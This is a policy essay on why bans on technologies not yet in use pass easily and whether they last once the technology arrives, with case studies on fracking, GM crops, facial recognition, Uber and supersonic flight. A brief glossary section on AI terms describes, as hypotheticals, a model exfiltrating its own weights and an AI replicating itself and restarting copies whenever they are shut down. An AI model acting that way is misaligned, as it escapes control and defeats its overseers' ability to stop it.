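# Banning a technology before it is used: why such bans pass easily and whether they last

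## Advance prohibitions and the terms needed to discuss them

An advance prohibition is a rule that forbids a technology, or something the technology can do, before anyone bound by the rule makes serious use of it. Legislatures and city councils pass such rules, and companies write them into their policies. Many recent examples concern facial recognition, software that matches a photograph of a face against a database of known people. In *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*, Spivack and Garvie (2023) count ten municipalities in California and Massachusetts that had banned it by July 2020.

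A ban counts as "advance" if the people it binds have no working use of the technology to give up, even if others already use it. American police forces have run facial recognition searches since at least 2001, and by 2016 about a quarter of the country's nearly 18,000 agencies had access to a system. A city council that voted for a ban in 2019 was therefore acting after the technology had come into use, but the ban was still an advance one if the city's own police had no working use of it. If they were already running searches, the same wording made an ordinary ban, which required them to stop.

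Journalists and campaigners often write "preemptive ban". The phrase is confusing because American lawyers use "preemption" to mean that a higher level of government cancels a rule. "Override" is a plainer word for that, and overrides are one way advance prohibitions end.

### Rules that resemble an advance prohibition

A moratorium is a prohibition intended to end on a set date or when a condition is met, and it can be imposed before a technology is used. In early 2020, Springfield, Massachusetts, paused facial recognition until 2025. A Maryland bill of the same year proposed a one-year pause that would lapse without another vote. A 2019 bill in the Massachusetts legislature set a condition instead. Government use would stay illegal until legislators passed a statute that named the permitted users and purposes and set rules for audits. If legislators did nothing, the Maryland bill would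 make the technology legal again with no safeguards, a risk that Spivack and Garvie point out, while the Massachusetts bill would keep government use illegal. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, has the same effect as the Maryland bill, whatever the law is called. California's 2019 law against facial recognition on police body cameras, for example, ran only until January 2023.

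A licence requirement also prohibits an activity by default, but it lets an official authorise it. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places permits on a spectrum from exemption, where nobody needs permission, to prohibition, where nobody can get it. Permits close to prohibition make the activity illegal until an agency approves a particular applicant, while those close to exemption keep it legal until the agency withdraws a general approval. Some rules combine categories, such as New York's 2020 measure on biometric technology in schools, which amounts to a moratorium followed by a licence requirement. According to the text in *European Biometric Surveillance, Concrete Rules, and Uniform Enforcement* (2024), the measure forbade schools to buy or use the technology until July 2022 or until the commissioner authorised it, whichever came later.

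A disclosure duty does not ban a technology. A 2020 Indiana bill proposed requiring police agencies to post a policy on the impact and use of their surveillance technology, and to update it before using the technology for a new purpose. Agencies that met these requirements could keep using the technology.

The AI industry has its own variant, the if-then commitment, which is a promise to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a named capability level. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and calls the level that triggers the promise a tripwire. One of his tripwires, quoted by Transformer, is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment reported that by December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed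 frameworks of this kind, which all three have since revised. Unlike an advance prohibition, which forbids something before anyone does it, an if-then commitment leaves the developer free until the capability appears, and even then it often requires safeguards rather than a halt.

The word "ban" is used loosely. Keller and Appelman (2026), in *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, argue that scholars need to settle what technology bans are before they debate whether they are legitimate. They observe that bans are rarely complete prohibitions, and they study them mainly as public argument, sorting them by the reason supporters give: geopolitical rivalry, the protection of vulnerable groups, or the public interest. This classification helps to explain what a government hopes to signal, but it is less useful for judging whether a ban will last, because two bans with the same justification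 may differ in whether anyone was already using the technology when the ban passed.

Most bans contain exceptions, which are uses that the rule permits even though its general wording would forbid them. Baltimore's 2021 facial recognition ordinance exempted certain biometric security systems from the start. San Francisco realized it needed an exception only after passing its 2019 ban, which it amended within months so that city employees could unlock their work phones with their faces.

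### Four stages of a technology

To say whether a ban came "before use", one needs a rough scale of how far a technology has got.

Some technologies are only imagined, such as machines that have conscious experiences. Nobody has shown that one exists, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on creating them. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) places his proposal at one end of the range of possible policies.

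A technology is demonstrated when someone has made it work but the public cannot yet rely on it. Driverless cars are at this stage in any city that has had only test vehicles. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes that fully autonomous cars operated only in specific cities, although philosophers and engineers had long debated how they should behave in an unavoidable crash.

Shared electric scooters are an example of a technology in use. *Don't ban new technologies; experiment with them carefully* (Muldoon, 2019) cites 38.5 million rides and about 1,500 reported injuries. A city could still have removed the scooters, but doing so would have annoyed riders and angered the company.

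People rely on the private car. Where they live, how they get to work and how shops receive goods all depend on it, so a council that banned it would have to rebuild much else.

Arrival is the point, somewhere between demonstration and use, at which a forbidden technology works well enough that someone bound by the rule would gain by using or selling it. The definition does not require actual use, because a ban that people obey prevents it. Arrival matters politically because it creates a constituency, meaning the people and firms with enough at stake in a rule to organise for or against it. It also varies by place, since a product can be ordinary in one city and useless in another where the streets, the budget or the crime rate differ.

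### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of timing in technology policy comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that a government can still control a technology early in its life, but cannot yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

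Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the lead in petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, it was very hard to undo. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains why. Through a process Collingridge called entrenchment, technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

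*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. Because he expected prediction to fail, he recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. Legislators who ban a technology in advance are also deciding in ignorance, so by Collingridge's standard a good advance ban is easy to repeal. But a ban that is easy to repeal is presumably less likely to last.

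Croy objects that the dilemma ignores partial knowledge. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about cars. He also doubts that the advice is usable, because someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot work out how much to spend on keeping decisions reversible either. The first objection seems right for many advance prohibitions. Councillors who voted on facial recognition in 2019 were acting early for their own city, but they could look at eighteen years of police use elsewhere.

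Others disagree about whether early control is wise even where it is possible. Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, argues that the less settled a technology is, the more likely a rule is to go wrong, perhaps by cutting off benefits nobody had foreseen, and that regulators should therefore hold back. Muldoon would let most new products onto the street and deal with harms as they appear, because he thinks the harms are seldom irreversible, though he accepts that San Francisco's ban on the city's use of facial recognition may be sensible. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, argues by contrast that digital products are very hard to recall after release and that their makers can outspend and outlast their critics. He would use bans, which need not be permanent or absolute, to make companies ask permission first. Muldoon and Toyama disagree mainly about how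 reversible a product's effects are, which surely differs between a scooter and software that anyone can copy.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't predict whether a council's early ban will last, because Collingridge compared the difficulty of imposing control early with the difficulty of imposing it late, and did not consider the difficulty of *keeping* an early control. Theory won't settle the question, since it can be argued either way. Langdon Winner wrote in 1980, in a passage that appears in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), that choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, after which "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". If a ban keeps the equipment out, no local habit forms around it and the ban may hold. But a ban creates no equipment or investment of its own to protect it, and meanwhile the technology may become entrenched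 in the next county, where the council's voters can see it working.

### Terms for artificial intelligence

In proposals to restrict AI in advance, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can drop out of this group without changing, because someone else has built a better one. A rule for frontier models therefore applies to a shifting set of products.

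Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored in a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The Carnegie Endowment piece explains that a person who holds the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of that file out of the developer's control. A thief might carry the file out on disks, or the model itself might send it to an outside server if it had access to the company's network.

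Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up copies of itself and keeps them running without human help or approval. For example, a program might rent a server, install itself there, pay the bill with money it earned online, and start a new copy whenever someone shuts one down.

In automated AI research, AI does the work of building better AI. A model might propose a change to the way its successor learns, test it, and keep it if the scores improve. When each generation helps build the next, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

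These capabilities already trigger other rules. METR, a nonprofit, tests models for autonomy and for the ability to automate AI research. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Chris Painter, says one use of such tests is to set the thresholds at which a developer must tighten its information security.

### A question that evidence can answer

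When a government bans a technology before it arrives, how often does the ban survive the arrival, in what form, and what predicts its survival? The form matters because a ban can lose its effect without being repealed. Legislators may add exceptions until little of it remains, a state may override a city's ban, or the people it binds may find ways around it while the text stays the same.

Counting the laws still in force can overstate how well advance prohibitions last, since the count includes bans that nobody has wanted to break. Suppose councils pass 100 advance prohibitions, and in 70 cases the technology never becomes worth using there. In the other 30 cases it does, and councils repeal 15 of the bans and keep 15. The count then shows 85 of the 100 bans still in force, but the survival rate is only 50 per cent where the technology became worth using.

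News coverage causes the opposite error, making bans seem less durable than they are. Reporters can cover the vote on a repeal, the dispute around it and usually a related crime, but they have little to report when a ban stays in place. New Orleans, whose council banned police facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022, is much better known than towns whose bans never faced such a vote. If newspapers covered all 15 repeals in the example and only five of the survivals, a reader would put the survival rate at 25 per cent.

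Matthijs Maas studies technologies that governments and firms chose not to build. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people remember the failures of arms control but pay little attention to weapons that were never built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. His list now has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the early electric car's decline to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but weak batteries would explain it at least as well. Maas also warns against dismissing every case this way, because observers are quick to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Mechanised sawmills would have been profitable in England, but investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

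Telling a tested ban from an untested one requires evidence beyond the text of the law. A police chief's request for an exception, a vendor's lobbying or an attempt at evasion would show that someone wanted what the ban forbids. Without such evidence, one can look at similar places that have no ban. If police there bought the technology and kept paying for it, the ban was probably preventing other police from doing the same.

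## Why a ban on an unused technology meets little opposition

When a council bans a technology that nobody in town uses, nobody loses anything they already have, which largely explains why such bans meet little opposition. Residents who would have benefited from the technology later also seldom object. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have offered several reasons for this, some much better supported than others.

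### Nobody is organised against it

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule costs one company $1 million a year and saves each of 100,000 residents $20. The residents gain $2 million, twice what the company loses. The company will pay a lobbyist $100,000 to fight the rule. A resident who spends an evening at a hearing, however, gives up more than $20 worth of time, and will get the $20 anyway if others do the work. Each resident therefore waits for the others, which economists call free riding, and the group never organises.

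People who would benefit from a technology that has not arrived are in a weaker position than Olson's residents, who at least know they are affected. The firm that would sell the technology in the town may not exist yet, the people it would hire have other jobs, and no trade association collects dues from either.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea to both sides of a dispute. He doubted the popular theory that industries capture their regulators, so in the late 1970s he sent students to study how regulatory agencies worked, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers. His book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from a Stanford teaching page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

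| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organised opponent (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: the winners lobby and hardly anyone resists (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise (welfare increases) |

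A ban on an unused technology usually belongs under majoritarian politics, since many people might be a little safer and many might miss a little convenience. Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classified *changes* in policy by how they shift costs and benefits, so the same ban can change category. Passing it after the technology arrives would mean confronting sellers and users, which is entrepreneurial politics. Repealing it would give those sellers and users a large gain and everyone else a small loss, which is client politics, where organised groups do best.

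A technology without local users can still have organised defenders, because a company that sells it elsewhere may worry that other places will copy the ban. But an organised industry does not always fight a ban. Eighteen companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. According to a forum post, *What does it take to ban a thing?*, DuPont backed international limits once it had substitutes to sell, and the gases brought in only 3 per cent of its revenue. The post is by a self-described non-expert and relies on a single article for most of its cases, but it makes sense that opposition depends on how much a company would lose as well as on whether it can organise.

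### Future winners do not know who they are

A resident who thinks carefully about the future may still vote for a ban that ends up hurting them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* how this can happen when all voters are rational and agree on the facts. They wrote about free trade, but their argument applies to any change whose winners nobody can fully identify beforehand.

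Imagine a town of 100 residents voting on whether to ban a technology. Forty of them know that they would gain 1 each if the town let it in (the unit could be a thousand dollars a year). The other 60 know only that 20 of them would gain 2 and 40 would lose 2. None of the 60 can tell which group they would fall into, so each works out the average:

(20 × 2 − 40 × 2) ÷ 60 ≈ −0.67

All 60 expect a loss, so the ban passes 60 to 40. If everyone then learns how the technology would affect them, the 20 who find out they would gain join the 40 who already knew they would, and repeal passes 60 to 40. The result changes because 20 people learn what their interests are, even though nobody's interests have changed.

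The gains and losses in this example cancel out, so the town as a whole loses nothing from the ban. But the result doesn't depend on that. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own version, 60 winners each gain 0.2 and 40 losers each lose 0.2, so the town would be better off overall, yet the majority still votes no.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept something they will regret. In another of the paper's examples, 10 people in 100 know that they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Those 90 gain about 0.015 on average, so everybody votes yes, and 70 people end up worse off. Uncertainty therefore produces a ban only when the undecided expect to lose on average.

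A town that lets the technology in finds out who gained and who lost, and can reverse its decision if it was a mistake. But if the town keeps the technology out, it learns nothing, so residents voting again a year later have the same reasons to vote no. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo.

A fully effective ban therefore stops people from learning that they would gain by repealing it. They need evidence from elsewhere, and general evidence may not be enough. In the example, news that 60 per cent of people in the next town came out ahead would not change any votes, because the residents already knew the proportions. They would have to learn *which* people came out ahead (shopkeepers but not tenants, say), and the next town would have to be similar enough to their own for the lesson to apply.

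Second-hand evidence also seems to persuade people less than experience does. In a laboratory market in *Why do Citizens Support Price Controls*, participants chose between free prices and a price cap. Information about the cap's effects reduced support for it, and experiencing those effects reduced support much more, though many participants still backed the cap even after shortages. Shoppers can see a shortage, but people living under a ban on an unused technology would find its effects harder to notice because they never had the technology.

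Fernandez and Rodrik found a difficulty with using a trial period as a remedy. If people must pay for training or equipment before they can benefit, fewer will think the expense worthwhile when they expect the permission to end. Some would therefore vote against a trial even though they would support a permanent change.

The paper's real-world evidence comes from Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses opposed freer trade, authoritarian governments imposed it anyway, and the same businesses became its firmest defenders. This fits the model, but it also fits another explanation. Ciccone (2004), in a comment published under the same title, argues that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards. Once they have moved, their interests have changed, and they will vote to keep the reform even if they would have rejected it beforehand with full knowledge of its effects.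 The distinction matters for technology because buying new machinery gives a farmer a new reason to defend it.

The model also leaves out how much people care, since each person has one vote whether they would lose a livelihood or a convenience. Lobbying is one way for people with more at stake to gain more influence, which again raises Olson's problem of who can organise.

### A vote that costs the politician nothing

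Politicians have their own reasons to support banning a technology before it is used. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of the US Congress put much of their effort into "position-taking", or making public statements and casting votes on matters their constituents care about. Voters reward the position whether or not it leads to a result, partly because a single member can rarely claim to have caused one.

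A vote to ban an unused technology pleases people who fear it, and the people the ban will eventually inconvenience have not noticed yet. Most other positions anger someone immediately, as when a vote to close a power station pleases some constituents but infuriates the people who work there. When the technology is unused, no department has to give up equipment and no employer threatens to leave. The European Union's ban on social scoring, a practice the ban's supporters associated mainly with China, probably had some of this appeal.

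Mayhew's argument fits a city council less well, because one vote in nine can decide the outcome. It is also hard to test, since a sincere councillor and a calculating one cast the same vote. The details of a ban offer some evidence. Councillors who fund enforcement or let residents sue over violations presumably expect someone to want to break the rule. A ban with neither provision costs less and is easier to explain as position-taking.

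Ordinary voters have even less to lose than politicians, because one ballot among thousands almost never decides anything. The price-cap experiment offers some evidence that it matters whether a person's choice decides the outcome. Participants whose own choice determined which system they would live under were less likely to keep endorsing the cap after it turned out badly.

### Distance in time

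Psychologists have proposed that people follow their principles more readily when the consequences are far away. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, tested this with policies that people thought they *should* support but did not *want* to, such as raising petrol prices to reduce pollution, or limiting fishing, which would make fish more expensive. Half the participants read that the policy would start as soon as possible, and the other half that it would start in the distant future, for example in two years. Support was stronger in the second group. The four studies had more than 900 participants in total, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*.

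*Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) describes a field experiment by Anna Breman with a similar result. Among monthly donors who had agreed to give more to a charity, those whose increase would begin in two months raised their donations by 32 per cent more than those whose increase would begin in one. Milkman and colleagues suggest that governments could win support for unpopular climate measures by scheduling them further ahead.

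Rogers and Bazerman explained their result partly by construal level theory, according to which people focus on the purpose of distant events and the practical details of near ones. On this view, people would associate a petrol tax with cleaner air if it started in two years, but with more expensive petrol if it started tomorrow.

The theory has since done badly in large replications. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In its test of distance in time, which had 2,941 participants, the effect on abstract thinking was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reported that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate. Defenders of the theory reply in *The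 Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that other recent studies, with large samples and plans registered in advance, support it.

Calderon and colleagues measured how abstractly people think and did not ask about policies, so the lock-in effect could be real even if its explanation is wrong. But research on policy preferences is mixed too. In a 2018 survey covered by Ensia (2019), Americans preferred plans that would start phasing out fossil-fuel cars by 2030 to plans that would start later. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies, including Rogers and Bazerman's, offered people a single option, either now or later. They present evidence that letting people commit in advance has less consistent effects than those studies implied.

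It is also unclear whether future lock-in applies to advance prohibitions. Rogers and Bazerman delayed the start of a policy, whereas an advance prohibition usually starts at once but doesn't require anyone to give something up until later. The harm it prevents is also in the future, which may reduce support. In the market experiments in *Time Delay and Support for Taxation* (Tiezzi and Xiao, 2013), people were less willing to accept a tax on harmful activity when the harm came later.

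A simpler explanation is that people resist rules when they can picture what they will lose. Boehm's *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies* summarises survey data and six experiments with 4,629 participants on measures such as car bans and vaccination mandates. People reacted worse to these measures before they took effect than afterwards, and this reaction was associated with a focus on personal losses. People who have never used a banned technology can name few such losses, unlike people who drive to work and face a car ban.

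In *Beware Commitment*, Robin Hanson draws a more cynical conclusion from the lock-in study. He argues that people like to sound idealistic about distant choices but avoid arrangements that would hold them to their ideals. If he is right, easy passage of an advance ban is weak evidence that people will put up with it later.

### Fracking bans with and without gas

If these explanations are right, bans should meet more resistance where people already profit from a technology. Fracking, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas, allows a rough test because geology determines which places have any to extract.

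In May 2012, Vermont became the first US state to ban fracking. It had no gas production and no known reserves worth drilling. Its House of Representatives passed the final bill 103 to 36. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's national lobby, objected, but Vermont had no gas industry of its own to join it. The ban is still law but untested, since nobody has had much reason to drill there.

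When residents of Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking in November 2014, companies had been fracking there for years and the city had more than 270 gas wells, so this was not an advance ban. Opponents raised about $700,000, roughly nine times as much as supporters, and most of the money came from energy companies. The ban still passed with about 59 per cent of the vote. An oil and gas trade association and a state agency sued the next day. In May 2015 Texas passed a law, HB 40, that overrode local fracking bans, and the city council repealed Denton's ban the following month.

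Denton's ban passed, although on the simplest version of Olson's argument it should have failed. The people who profited from the city's gas mostly lived elsewhere. In *Fracking and environmental (in)justice in a Texas city*, Fry, Briggle and Kincaid (2015) traced who owned the mineral rights and found that residents held about 1 per cent of the value extracted. Residents had to live with the noise and the lorries. Most of the owners had no vote in the city, though they and the drilling companies had far more influence in the state capital.

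In New York State, more than 150 municipalities adopted bans or moratoria while the state was still deciding whether to allow large-scale fracking, most of them before the technology was in use there. Along the Pennsylvania border, where the gas looked most profitable, many town boards declined to ban drilling or passed resolutions in favour of leaving the decision to the state. This would be expected if landowners hoping for royalties had organised against bans.

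Some bans on unused technologies do meet opposition. Dryden, New York, banned fracking in 2011 although one company held leases on more than a third of the town's land and had spent about $5 million there. The company sued, and in 2014 the state's highest court upheld the ban. The state announced its own ban that December, so no drilling boom ever tested the local rules.

In *Whose Backyard and What's at Issue?* (2016), a statistical study of these local decisions, Fedor Dokshin argues that no single motive explains them. Some communities objected to drilling nearby, some opposed the industry wherever it operated, and others wanted the income. In his account, local stakes mattered, but so did political conviction, including in places where drilling was unlikely.

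### Bans on genetically modified crops

In March 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, approved the first county ban in the United States on growing genetically modified crops. Local farmers mostly grew wine grapes and pears, and none was known to be growing a modified crop. CropLife America, a trade association for pesticide and seed companies, still spent more than $600,000 against the measure, several times what the supporters had. The measure won about 57 per cent of the vote and has stayed in force.

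A national industry was evidently willing to spend heavily in a county where it had almost nothing to sell, presumably because it feared other counties would follow. Some tried that November. Marin County approved a similar ban with about 61 per cent of the vote, while Butte County, where commercial farming is a much larger business, rejected one by about the same margin.

Supporters of Mendocino's ban included organic farmers and winemakers, who could hope to sell their produce as free of modified genes. In Wilson's terms, the ban had a concentrated group of beneficiaries. Such a group may still defend a ban years later, after the people who voted for it out of general unease have lost interest.

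Maui County, Hawaii, had much more at stake locally, because Monsanto and Dow grew modified seed crops there and employed hundreds of people. In November 2014 the county's voters considered a moratorium that would stop the cultivation until the county had studied its safety. Opponents spent nearly $8 million, while supporters spent less than $100,000. The moratorium passed by about 1,100 votes out of about 45,000 cast for or against it.

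The county's ban never took effect. The companies went to court within days, and in June 2015 a federal judge ruled that the county had no power to impose it. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016, holding that federal law overrode the ban for crops still in regulated field trials and that Hawaii law did not allow a county to ban commercial ones.

In Denton and Maui, well-funded local opponents of a ban lost the vote, but the companies then turned to a state legislature and the courts and won there. The industries had much less reason to keep fighting after the votes in Vermont and Mendocino.

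### Different stakes or different values?

Different values may instead explain the bans in places like Vermont and Mendocino. Both have many environmentalist voters and might have passed the same bans even if Vermont had gas underground and Mendocino grew modified maize. Marin is far more liberal than Butte, so values could explain their results as easily as farming does.

Economic stakes and values are hard to separate because each can affect the other. Voters who dislike an industry may keep it out, so no local jobs come to depend on it. Where the industry already operates, people who earn their living from it may become more tolerant of its risks. A simple comparison of places with and without bans would mix these effects together.

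A better test is to compare a technology that has local users with one that has none, within the same electorate. Vermont's legislature banned fracking, which no local business depended on, but it did not ban genetically modified crops, although many Vermonters distrusted them and dozens of town meetings had passed resolutions against them. The state's dairy farmers widely grew modified maize to feed their cows. In 2014 the legislature instead required labels on modified food, and it exempted milk and meat from animals that had eaten modified feed.

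Vermont banned fracking but only required labels on genetically modified food, with an exception for dairy. Both laws came from the same voters and much the same political culture, which suggests that local stakes mattered. But this is only one state, and Vermonters may also have feared polluted wells more than genetically modified maize.

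## How bans are undone once a technology has users and sellers

Bans on unused technologies pass easily because the people they will hurt do not yet know it. Once the technology works, some of them find out. A resident tries the product in the next county and wants it at home. A company can estimate the sales it is losing and hire someone to get the ban lifted. If the company builds a factory, its workers and the surrounding town also have wages at stake.

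Pressure to lift a ban also grows when a neighbouring place allows the technology, because voters can see it working there and politicians may worry about falling behind. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wants to lift the American ban on supersonic airliners partly to beat China in developing them, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*.

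People also tend to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to randomly chosen students and let others offer to buy them. The owners asked for roughly twice what the buyers would pay. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later found no such gap when participants had more training in how the trading worked, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain.

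Loss aversion works against a ban only if people already have the technology. If everyone obeys the ban, nobody has anything to lose, so a seller who wants the ban lifted has a reason to get the product to people first, legally or not.

### Growing too big to ban

Some companies go into a business expecting to get the law changed, and make that a major part of their plans. Barry and Pollman (2016) named this practice in the law article *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (final version 2017). Uber, for example, began selling rides in cities that restricted the trade to licensed taxis, and set out to change the rules. A carmaker that lobbies against stricter emissions limits, by contrast, is protecting a business that is already legal.

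A company starts trading under a generous reading of the law. If officials object, it can argue that lawmakers did not have its product in mind. Then it grows as fast as possible, even at a loss. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it paid part of the cost of each ride, but it gained passengers who might complain if a city banned the service.

When regulators do act, the company asks its users for help. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote to him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York in 2015, Uber added a button to its app that supposedly showed waiting times under the mayor's proposed limits but always showed 25 minutes. City hall received more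 than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman argue that the strategy suits products that can spread quickly and companies that are in regular contact with their users. It helps if some users are wealthy, because politicians respond to them, and if others are sympathetic, such as a driver who was struggling to pay a mortgage. The penalty also matters, because a company can treat a modest fine as a business expense. In some states, though, running an unlicensed money transfer service is punishable by prison, and payment companies have been more cautious there.

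A ban on selling something to the public is easiest to undo when its wording is vague and the only penalty is a fine on the company. A ban on a city's own use of a technology, such as police facial recognition, is harder for a seller to undo, because the seller can't build a local customer base without the city's cooperation.

Barry and Pollman think the practice can do some good by removing laws that survive only because a small group profits from them. But they expect companies to try to remove useful laws too if there is money in it. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) treats this kind of lawbreaking as an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. That seems fair when the public has the final say, which is not always the case.

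### People who adapt to a rule defend it

Rules can gain supporters too. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999, argue that people spend money adapting to a policy and then have more reason to keep it. They found the usual explanation for why policies last, that the people who benefit lobby to keep them, incomplete. Farmers who can organise to keep a subsidy could presumably have organised to get it in the first place, so the usual explanation does not show that introducing the subsidy made any difference.

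In their model, a firm chooses between two lines of business, and a policy favours the second. Suppose, for example, that the firm earns 10 a year in the first line and 14 in the second when the policy is in force, and that switching in either direction costs 3. A firm still in the first line would pay up to 1 to have the policy next year, since it would gain 4 in profit and spend 3 on switching. A firm that had already switched would pay up to 7, because it would keep the extra 4 and avoid spending 3 to switch back. If persuading the politician costs 4, only the firm that has switched will pay, so the policy survives because it was in force earlier and led the firm to switch.

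The model assumes that citizens who lose from the policy never lobby against it, because each loses too little. If they organised, they could outbid the firm and end the policy. The policy can also end if many firms benefit from it and each leaves the lobbying to the others.

Coate and Morris predict that policies last longer when people have spent more money adapting to them. This suggests that many advance bans will be weakly defended, because most bans on unused technologies don't require anyone to do anything, so few people adapt to them. There may be exceptions, such as an organic grower in Mendocino County who built a brand on the county's ban on genetically modified crops. Meanwhile, firms in places that allow the technology are investing in it, which gives them reasons to keep it legal.

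Coate and Morris also remark that before a technology exists, every place in effect has a policy against it. Businesses adapt to its absence and may ask for a real ban when it appears. Established sellers can also be powerful defenders of an existing rule. Many American states require carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and Tesla has fought these laws because it wants to sell directly. Barry and Pollman report that car dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates in the 2011–12 election cycle, while Tesla gave $500. Tesla has since hired lobbyists and won in several states, but dealers have blocked it in others.

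A policy may also last because people stop thinking about it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared American state referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed (discussed in Cowen 2023, *Persistence in policy*). Passing raised the chance that the policy was in force decades later by more than 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff attributes much of this to declining public attention after the vote. Most of these policies were not technology bans, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a ban without active defenders will soon disappear, since someone still has to want it repealed enough to reopen the question.

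### An illustration of how long a ban might last

These pressures can be put into a simple condition. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it against real bans. A ban lasts while:

(yearly gain from lifting it) × (share spent on lobbying) < (cost of winning repeal) + (what defenders will spend)

Suppose lifting a ban would be worth $1 million a year to the companies that want to sell the technology, and this amount doubles every year. They spend 10 per cent of it on lobbying, and winning repeal costs $2 million. Their spending starts at $100,000 a year and reaches $2 million after about 4.3 years, when the gain has grown twentyfold.

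Now suppose defenders will spend $6 million to keep the ban. The companies then need $8 million, so the gain has to grow eightyfold, which takes about 6.3 years. Repeal costs four times as much but is delayed by only two years, because the gain doubles every year.

The result depends heavily on how fast the gain grows. If it grew by 10 per cent a year instead of doubling, repeal would take about 31 years without defenders and 46 with them. If it stopped growing at $15 million a year, the companies would never spend more than $1.5 million and the ban would last indefinitely. A ban on a product with a small market may therefore last longer than a much better defended ban on a product with a large one.

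The condition omits several factors. Voters may care about a ban for reasons that money does little to change, and a scandal can suddenly make repeal harder or easier. A company that expects a large market in ten years may borrow money to lobby now, before it has any sales. The cost of repeal also depends on who has the power to grant it, so companies have a reason to look for the cheapest route.

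### Repeal: supersonic flight over land

American airlines had no supersonic aircraft when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but the public already knew about sonic booms. The FAA says test flights over St Louis and Oklahoma City in the 1960s shook buildings and shattered glass. In 1968 a boom blew out 200 windows at the Air Force Academy's chapel in Colorado and injured a dozen people, according to NASA. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the British-French Concorde early in 1973, shortly before the ban.

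The ban stayed in place after Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The Texas airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, but kept it below the speed of sound. British Airways and Air France together had only fourteen Concordes, and no American company made a supersonic airliner, so few people in the United States had much to gain from repeal.

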